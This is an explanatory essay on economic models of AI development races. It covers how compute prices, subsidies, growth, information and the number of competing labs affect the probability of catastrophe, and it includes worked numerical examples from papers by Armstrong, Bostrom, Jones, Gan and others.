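Polborn's model has no wasted effort, because players choose how tightly to restrain their technology, and loosening the restraints takes no effort. Suppose that two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium gives a 7 percent chance of catastrophe when decisiveness is 3, and about 42 percent when it is 30. Rent dissipation is zero in both cases. In the same example, a more dangerous technology leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, because restraint takes no effort and the players tighten it by exactly enough to offset the added danger.

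### What these results rest on

In the contest, every unit of effort is equally dangerous. The proof also holds if the cumulative hazard grows with the square of total effort, which is one way to represent stronger systems being harder to control. It can fail if effort is harmless up to some level and dangerous beyond it, because the teams may respond to a more dangerous technology by stopping closer to the safe level. Suppose that ten teams compete for a prize of 100 and the first 50 units of effort are harmless. Doubling the hazard of each further unit from 0.025 to 0.05 then lowers P from about 21 percent to 16 percent. The contest also leaves out timing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that pause give safety time to catch up, so the same total effort could be less dangerous if spread over more years.

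Effort falls only because the teams know how dangerous their work is. If they ignored the danger, ten teams would spend 90 at any value of λ. Doubling λ from 0.002 to 0.004 would then raise P from about 16 percent to 30 percent, with no change in effort. Spending alone is therefore not a reliable measure of danger, since it can fall without the race becoming safer and stay steady while the danger changes.

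The comparison between two teams and ten also assumes that the losers' effort is as dangerous as the winner's. The result would be different if only the winning team could cause a catastrophe, or if the teams shared a fixed pool of resources.

The rule about λL compares harm to outsiders with effort that has no other use, so it overstates the waste where the labs' spending produces useful research. Outsiders might also gain from a race, for example through earlier medical advances, and those gains would have to be subtracted from the expected harm. The contest also has no risk when nobody is racing. In reality, a single lab with no rivals would create some danger, and only the risk above that level is a cost of the race.

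Finally, λ stays the same however hard the teams compete. More effort brings a catastrophe closer, and none of it makes the technology safer. But a lab whose customers would leave after a serious failure might compete partly by making its systems more reliable, in which case a more intense race could lower λ.

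## The view that more racing need not mean more danger

If every unit of effort adds the same danger, more effort always means more risk. But effort can also make a race safer. A lab with more computing power can afford more safety research. A lab that moves faster spends less time running systems it can't fully control. And a lab whose products fail may lose customers to a more careful rival. (Some models suggest other routes to the same conclusion. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, finds that extra competitors beyond the first two make players less reckless. Fear of a shared disaster might also restrain racers, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes conditions in which it doesn't.)

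### Resources that buy safety as well as speed

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager ask how the price of computing power, or compute, affects safety. Each team buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount X_p to improve its system's performance, p, and an amount X_s to improve its safety, s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive compute is, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow as a team uses more of it. With β = 0.5, for example, a team needs four times the compute to double its performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the team puts more compute into safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

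A team's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, as in a Tullock contest. The number s gives the odds against that team causing a disaster, so s = 10 means ten chances in eleven that it doesn't. In the main version of the model any team can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each team a further amount d. If σ is the chance that there is no disaster, a team's expected payoff is

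σ·V·q − (1 − σ)·d − r(X_p + X_s).

The paper's first claim is that more expensive compute makes a race between identical teams safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is smaller, cheaper compute makes the race safer.

The reason is returns to scale, the economists' term for how output changes when all inputs grow in proportion. Suppose a team multiplies all its compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α. The extra performance compute multiplies p by c^β, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by c^(α−θβ), so s rises only if θ is below α/β. With α = β = 0.5, four times the compute multiplies the odds against disaster by 1.41 if θ is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and multiplies them by 0.71 if θ is 1.5.

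Teams can also change how they divide their compute, so the full answer depends on the equilibrium. Suppose two teams compete for a prize of 100, each would lose a further 100 in a disaster, either can cause one, A is 10 and B is 1. (These numbers are invented.) Solving the model at two compute prices gives:

| θ | Total spending, price 1 | Total spending, price 4 | Catastrophe probability, price 1 | Catastrophe probability, price 4 |
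|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 26 | 14.0% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 17 | 15.9% | 14.5% |

In each row the teams spend about the same at either price, so they get roughly four times as much compute when it is cheap. When θ is 0.5, the race with more compute is the safer one, and a tax on compute would make matters worse. When θ is 1.5, the tax would help. (The rows are not comparable with one another, because changing θ also changes how much safety a team gets from a given amount of compute.)

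Nobody knows which row describes AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, though they cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models get larger. That finding is mildly encouraging, but a test of whether a model gives harmful answers is weak evidence about whether people could control a much stronger one.

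Their second claim is that a large enough subsidy to one team can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that a disaster would leave the teams worse off. Once its rivals have no realistic chance of winning, the favoured team can stop pushing performance and spend its subsidized compute on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, because the race is still on and the team may use the help to go faster. The claim fails if a team values performance for its own sake, as a lab might if a better model earned more money even without rivals. Because the subsidy works by ending the race, the claim supports giving a team more resources but offers little support for racing.

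The effect of a moderate subsidy on safety depends on which team receives it. If one team is better at turning compute into performance and θ is high, helping that team is safer than helping its rival, because a wider lead relieves some of the competitive pressure. In the paper's example, though, giving no subsidy is safer still. Helping the team that fears a disaster more can also raise the risk, because the other team may cut corners on safety to keep up.

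Most of this model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager computed the equilibrium numerically at selected parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They describe these claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. Teams in the model also cannot enter or leave the race.

Later work supports the view that more resources can either raise or lower risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. The effect reverses once there are so many firms that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers have enough to pursue it alongside capability.

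Gan finds that labs offset only part of a gain in safety by going faster. When a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, racing labs increase the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute they have left. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 percent to about 54 percent. The rule makes labs devote more compute to safety, but simply giving them more compute need not have that effect.

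### When going slower adds exposure

Suppose a lab runs a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and only a better successor will end the danger. If the successor takes 24 months to build instead of 12, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 11 percent to about 21 percent. Going slower therefore increases the risk unless somebody uses the extra year to make the system or its successor safer.

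*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this reasoning to technology as a whole. It starts with state risk, where the hazard at any moment depends on society's level of technology. Total risk then depends on how long society spends at each level. Moving through every level twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard, while stopping permanently at any level with some hazard makes a catastrophe eventually certain. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for survival to be possible, speeding up makes survival more likely. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

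This is a good argument against halting technology permanently at a dangerous stage. It is a much weaker defence of an AI race, because it assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances. Enough acceleration then reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. An AI race resembles this counterexample if labs develop capabilities faster while safety research continues at its old pace.

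Gan's model assumes that a month of safety research cuts all the hazard still ahead by about 8 percent, but waiting for that research adds a month of exposure to present systems. If the hazard still ahead adds up to 1, waiting a month cuts it by about 0.08, so waiting is safer unless the present hazard is above 8 percent a month. If the hazard ahead adds up to only 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 percent a month. Delay therefore helps most while present systems are fairly safe and the dangerous ones are still to come.

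In Gan's scenario, whose numbers are not estimates, a rule that delays all three racing labs by 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, slowing down adds danger at every pace of research. So the argument that delay adds danger holds only if safety learning is slow or absent, and its defenders have to explain why it would be.

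A race could itself make safety research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much of this research evaluates how dangerous a system is, and that such evaluation loses much of its value if developers won't hold back when the results are bad. This effect is a reason to fear the race and doesn't justify speeding it up.

### When the danger comes from change

Gan's model also includes the danger of building a new system, as opposed to living with an old one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. They make the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard at each moment by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ−1).

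A stretch of development with a cumulative hazard of 0.2 has an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed lowers that chance to about 10 percent if ζ is 0, leaves it at 18 percent if ζ is 1, and raises it to 33 percent if ζ is 2. When ζ is 1, each new system carries a fixed risk, however soon it is built. ζ would be above 1 if, for example, labs in a hurry tested each new system less thoroughly. People who worry about racing expect this, so assuming a low ζ comes close to assuming that they are wrong.

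*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives another case in which speed adds danger. In its scenario where advanced AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risks, faster growth raises the hazard of extinction.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

Growth might also reduce risk indirectly. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to an extra dollar of consumption, so they become willing to give up more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who weighs consumption against safety at first accepts a rising hazard and later gives up consumption to reduce it. Faster growth makes that reduction start sooner. It also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful now.

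In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about another 25 years, and then falls. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain even if the model's assumptions hold. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

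The same planning can make speed safer when the danger comes from change, since ζ can then be somewhat above 1 without acceleration adding risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit, because it treats one safety effort as protecting against every dangerous project. Monitoring sewage for new diseases may work that way, but safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself does not. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth faster than that rate would add risk.

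The weak point of this argument is its reliance on a planner. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that in most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified even if future generations counted for nothing. A society that spends far less is not behaving as the planner would. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the argument, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This seems right, and it matters more for a race than for growth in general. Two countries that are both willing to pay for safety may each decline to, for fear that the other will pull ahead.

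Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technology, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

### Accepting more danger for the sake of the benefits

Some economists and philosophers argue that faster AI may be worth the added danger. This differs from arguing that there is no added danger, although both arguments lead people to oppose delay.

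In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from using the AI for another year is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, compared with a gain of 10 percent. It makes sense to continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

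How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. If it loses value slowly (what economists call log utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the loss is 12 percent against a gain of 10, and society shouldn't start. But Jones finds that even large risks can be worth taking if AI also lengthens lives, because the benefit is then in the same units as the loss.

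In Jones's model, every extra year of using the AI still adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the model implicitly sets ζ at 1, so reaching the same stopping point faster doesn't change the total risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them a longer expected life when (1 − x)·1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

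In Bostrom's models, some delay is often best when waiting makes the launch safer. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years while researchers study the finished system. A race may undermine this plan, because a lab with a rival a few weeks behind has to give up its lead to pause.

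The main cost of delay in these models is that people go on dying of ordinary causes, which is a real cost but not a risk of catastrophe. A simple model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, shows that the best time to launch depends heavily on which deaths count. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard lowers the chance of surviving until then. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10 percent risk, and each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent. If the only background hazard is a 0.1 percent annual chance that humanity dies out, the best wait is about 33 years, by which time the launch risk is 2 percent. If the hazard is instead an individual's chance of dying, about 2.5 percent a year, the best wait is zero, even though the AI is equally dangerous. Bostrom's forum version of *Optimal Timing for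 Superintelligence* leaves for future work the question of which timing minimises existential risk.

### Safety as a selling point

People who buy a driverless car want one that drives well and doesn't crash. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* uses this example to show how θ could be low or negative, since buyers may count a system as performing well only if it is also safe. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = −0.5, four times the compute multiplies the odds against disaster by about 2.8. More compute always makes identical teams safer when θ is negative, because θ is then below α/β, which is positive.

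Labs also sell to other businesses, which have their own reputations to protect. The model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives some theoretical support for expecting competition among those businesses to help with safety.

The driverless car example also shows the limits of this argument. A car maker can invest in better sensors, which may improve both performance and safety. It can also let an existing car drive itself on city streets as well as highways. This makes the car more useful to customers, but keeping it equally safe costs more. AI labs face a similar choice when they decide how much an AI agent may do without asking a person first.

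Customers are most likely to punish faults they notice and suffer from, such as wrong answers or leaked data. They have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers, and they can't easily compare labs on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A car maker can lose customers after its cars crash, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no customers to punish the lab responsible. Competition for customers could therefore make AI products more reliable every year while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

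Competition for customers would also have to reduce the danger by a lot. In the Tullock contest with catastrophe risk, going from two teams to ten raised the chance of catastrophe from 8.1 to 14.1 percent. To bring it back down to 8.1 percent with ten teams, the hazard of each unit of effort would have to fall by almost half, from 0.002 to about 0.00103. A smaller cut would be enough if effort stayed the same, but the teams try harder when the technology is safer, which raises their total effort from 76 to 82. If competition for customers cut the hazard by only a quarter, ten teams would still create a risk of about 11 percent.

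## Does each additional team raise the risk?

In the Tullock contest with catastrophe risk, ten teams were more dangerous than two partly because every team's effort added danger, even if the team lost. This is called every-team risk, where any team can cause a catastrophe. Under winner-only risk, only the winning team can cause one.

If each of n teams independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore P = 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 4.0 percent for two teams, 9.6 percent for five and 18.3 percent for ten. If only the winning team can cause a catastrophe, P is 2 percent for any number of teams, as long as extra rivals don't change how careful the winner is.

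Rendall and colleagues compare a race among several powers to global Russian roulette, in which each power adds its own risk of catastrophe. They fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If each power ran a separate 10 percent risk, the combined risk would be 19 percent with two powers and 27 percent with three.

These sums assume that the teams' failures are unrelated, which is doubtful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that the risks are correlated, because developers increasingly build their systems in the same way and may share the same faults. If one common flaw accounted for all the danger, ten teams would fail together or not at all, and P would stay at 2 percent. If a common flaw accounted for half of each team's 2 percent risk, P for ten teams would be about 10 percent instead of 18.

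A new rival also changes what the other teams do, and the change can go in either direction. Suppose that in the same Tullock contest, with a prize of 100 and λ = 0.002, only the winner's effort is dangerous. A team's expected payoff is then e^(−λx_i)·V·x_i/X − x_i, and in equilibrium each team's effort x satisfies V(n−1)/(n²x) = e^(λx) + λV/n.

| Teams | Effort of each, winner-only risk | Catastrophe probability, winner-only risk | Catastrophe probability, every-team risk |
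|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.7% | 14.1% |

As more teams join, each one tries less hard, so the winner has advanced the technology less by the time it wins. If only the winner poses a catastrophe risk, extra teams therefore make this race safer, even though total effort rises.

The result depends on where the danger comes from. Here it comes from pushing the technology harder, which costs money, and a team with a small chance of winning won't spend much. If the danger came from skipping precautions instead, a small chance of winning might not deter a team, because skipping them requires no upfront spending.

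### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this second kind of danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

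A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the less recklessness helps a team. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That is enough to lift the least able team level with the most able one if µ is 1, but it makes up only a quarter of the difference if µ is 4.

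In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all teams choose the same s, which takes four steps to find.

1. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The number of rivals doesn't affect this.
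2. Winning gives the team s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the extra chance of winning is worth εes/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n on average.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or 0.

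When a team has more rivals, cutting corners improves its chance of winning by the same amount as before, but the team is less likely to be the one whose AI then fails. The temptation to cut corners therefore grows with the number of teams, even if enmity stays the same.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x balances the same gain and loss, and chooses s = x/(1 + e(n−1)), up to a maximum of 1. Able teams take more care because they expect to win without cutting corners. The ablest team always wins, and its average capability is nµ/(n+1). If µ is no more than 1 + e(n−1), the probability of disaster is therefore

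P = 1 − nµ/[(n+1)(1 + e(n−1))].

In the third case, everyone's capability is public, and only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must choose a level just below s − Δ to win. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses no level higher than that. The average gap is µ/(n+1), which shrinks as teams join, and a smaller gap leaves the leader less room for safety.

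The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two combinations of enmity and µ:

| Enmity and capability range | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | Own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | Own capability | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
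| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 27% | 44% |

When e and µ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 1/2 to 4/5 if teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 2/3 to 5/6 if they know their own capability or everyone's. All of this increase comes from changes in how teams behave, because only the winner can cause a disaster.

The table contains one exception. When e is 0.5, µ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Here µ is larger than 1 + e(n−1), so the ablest teams choose complete safety and only weaker ones take risks. The probability of disaster becomes

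P = [(1 + e(n−1))/µ]^n / (n+1).

Extra rivals make a team of any given ability less careful, but they also make a weak team less likely to win. With few teams, the second effect can be stronger, so adding a team can lower the risk.

It doesn't stay stronger for long. The same formula gives a risk of about 3.1 percent for three or four teams, 6.4 percent for six and 12.5 percent for seven. With ten teams, µ is no longer large enough for this formula to apply, and the earlier one gives 34 percent. As the number of teams grows without limit, the risk approaches 100 percent whatever the teams know. Because of the exception, an extra team doesn't always add danger in this model, but a crowded race is still risky.

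Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that only the winner's AI poses a risk in a footnote, arguing that a team that got a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions would have won the race. The argument holds if the first AI capable of causing a disaster also ends the race, either by causing one or by putting its owner permanently ahead. It is weaker if several labs reach that level within a few months of one another, because the losers' systems could still fail.

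### What teams know about their rivals

When enmity and µ are both 1, two teams are safer knowing nothing than knowing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can itself be a hazard, and that teams should sometimes keep what they know private. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the case for secrecy depends on how decisive the race is.

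Their model keeps the capabilities, safety levels and enmity of *Racing to the Precipice* but has only two players, which are states, and lets luck affect who wins. If k_i is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)].

The number m measures decisiveness. When m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. When m is very large, the state with the higher score is almost certain to win, as in the original model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

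A race in which states don't know any capabilities, including their own, is still at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. But public knowledge can now be either safer or more dangerous than private knowledge. When capabilities are public and two states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In a less decisive race, a small lead is worth less, so close rivals gain less by cutting corners and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, this switch happens at m = 6.

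Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without backing up the claim. The United States believed it was behind and quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, publicly showed how far Soviet space technology had come, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they are weak tests of it because it is easy to decide afterwards whether a gap was large or small.

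Information may also matter for reasons that a model with a single round of choices leaves out. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh study races over time and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A lab that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell whether the rival is holding back too.

The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has only two states, so it can't show what adding a third would do. It does suggest that the number of teams should matter less when the race is less decisive. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams are dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because they narrow the gap between the leaders. A narrow gap makes skimping on safety less tempting if luck will probably settle the outcome anyway.

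Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. They make overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. As γ falls from 1 to 0.5, danger rises. In a fully decisive race between two states that know nothing about capabilities, with enmity and µ both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent if only the winner's safety counts and 75 percent if both states' safety counts equally. With equal weights, a state's own precautions do half as much to protect it when it wins, so it takes fewer of them.

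This version still understates the risk when every team could cause a catastrophe. If two teams each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one, the average is 2 percent, but the chance that at least one does is nearly 4 percent. The increase from 50 to 75 percent comes entirely from weaker incentives, and counting each team's separate chance of failure would make it larger.

### More firms with the same total resources

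A new AI lab might bring resources that would otherwise have gone to something else, or it might take chips and researchers from existing labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the second case. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put less of it into safety and more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms share 100 units of resources equally, and each spends a fraction a of its share on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed, and the winner causes a catastrophe with probability a. A firm gets nothing if it loses or causes a catastrophe.

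1. If one firm raises its fraction by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ(n−1)/(n²a). Winning brings the prize with probability 1 − a, so the gain is δ(n−1)(1−a)/(n²a) of the prize.
2. The firm would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a catastrophe is now more likely by δ. This costs it δ/n of the prize.
3. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives a = (n−1)/(2n−1).

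When two firms race, they put 33 percent of their resources into speed. The share rises to 44 percent with five firms and 47 percent with ten, and the probability of catastrophe equals that share. The firms use 100 units in total in every case, so an economist who measured the cost of the race by total spending would find that extra firms add nothing to it.

Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few firms. Merging five firms into two would lower the risk by 11 percentage points, while merging ten into five would lower it by only 3. Other assumptions would change these numbers, but there is no reason to expect every extra firm to add the same risk.

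Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. When more firms than this compete, the race is so dangerous that the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, yet the firms keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in UChicago Harris that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

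An example with invented numbers helps explain this. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and a race among ten firms has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The winner then expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, while a firm that lets another build AGI expects −90. Before the winner is known, each firm has a one in ten chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 90 = −83 from racing. If one firm left and the danger stayed the same, that firm would expect −90, so it stays in, even though all ten would be better off with no race, which would leave each at zero.

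The reasoning has a gap when there are few firms, because a firm that leaves may make the race noticeably safer. In the example, leaving is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to below about 27.7 percent. One firm out of three could easily make that much difference, but one out of ten is less likely to, which helps explain why only a crowded market produces a race that every participant regrets.

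### Gan's model of two, three and four labs

In Gan's model, by contrast, a new lab brings its own computing power. The race covers a takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, chooses what share to use for capability research, and gives the rest to its customers. This is every-team risk, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

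Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, Π. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a lead is and equals 0.075 in the main example. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Each lab also has a business worth B, which it keeps if it loses the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

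Whether a lab slows down depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab delayed. Gan compares this value with a hurdle, the smallest value at which a racing lab would accept the delay. Gan derives the hurdle for N identical labs in three steps.

1. Each lab carries 1/N of the total hazard. If one lab alone delays by a month, the hazard therefore falls by only 1/N of the value of a month.
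2. The delay costs the lab r, because it gets its reward later, and κ(N−1)π/N, because it is less likely to win the prize. Here r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB).
3. The lab is indifferent when the benefit equals the cost. Multiplying both by N gives the racing hurdle, Nr + κ(N−1)π.

If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be just r, because a delay would remove the full hazard and leave everyone's odds of winning unchanged. With r at 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth three times B, Gan gets these results:

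| Labs | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The model assumes that the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. The rise from 53 to 81 percent therefore comes only from faster racing. With a fourth lab, capability research takes all the compute that safety doesn't use, and a fifth lab changes nothing because the others can't go any faster.

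The middle row of these figures is an assumption, and the other two rows follow from it. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research, and took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures also depend heavily on κ. Halving it would lower the risk with three labs to 49 percent, less than the risk with two labs at the original value. The number of labs may therefore matter less than how much a month's lead is worth, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' results also suggest.

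The assumption that each lab carries 1/N of the hazard is convenient but strange. It implies that when a third lab enters, the first two labs' systems become less dangerous. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total in the three-lab case. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

This is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. It falls beyond three labs because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs together stand to lose. The labs may therefore slow down a little when a fourth or fifth enters.

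Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. The hurdle is the same with two labs as with five, so each lab goes at the same pace, but five labs create two and a half times the cumulative hazard. The chance of catastrophe, worked out from other figures in the paper, is between 51 and 60 percent with two labs and between 83 and 90 percent with five. Gan does not prove that total risk always rises, and it would fall if labs slowed down enough when a new one entered.

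### When a rival makes a firm wait

*AI Safety and Competition* gives a reason why a second firm might slow the first one down. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. The first to release gains a larger market share. A release also shows everyone whether the system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, each firm learns something about its own from the other's release.

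If private tests are accurate, a firm learns little by watching its rival, and the advantage of releasing first can make both release too early. If the tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk of releasing first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more in total if both released at once. But a firm that waits may make the public safer.

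This mechanism works only if people can survive failures and learn from them. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, which prevents further harm. The second firm could learn nothing useful from an irreversible catastrophe. The argument is therefore stronger for systems whose faults show up in small accidents than for the dangers Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

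### How many teams would enter

So far this section has treated the number of teams as fixed, but teams decide whether to join, and strong competitors discourage weak ones. In the basic Tullock contest, a newcomer's first unit of effort gives it about a 1/X chance of winning, where X is the established teams' total effort. If the prize is V, that chance is worth V/X. With a prize of 100, two established teams exert 50 units in total, so the newcomer's first unit is worth 2. If the newcomer has to spend more than twice as much as they do for the same progress, it should stay out. With five established teams, a cost disadvantage of 25 percent is enough to keep it out.

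A fixed cost of entry has a similar effect. Each of n identical teams expects to gain V/n² from the contest, which is 6.25 with four teams and 4 with five. If it cost 5 just to assemble the staff and chips, four teams would enter and a fifth would not. The risk figures for ten teams may therefore describe a race that would never happen.

Other factors could draw more teams in. A runner-up may still have a profitable product, which reduces the loss from not winning. A government may care more about being first than about making money, and so may fund a team that no investor would. But governments don't always join races. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model takes entry as given, point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

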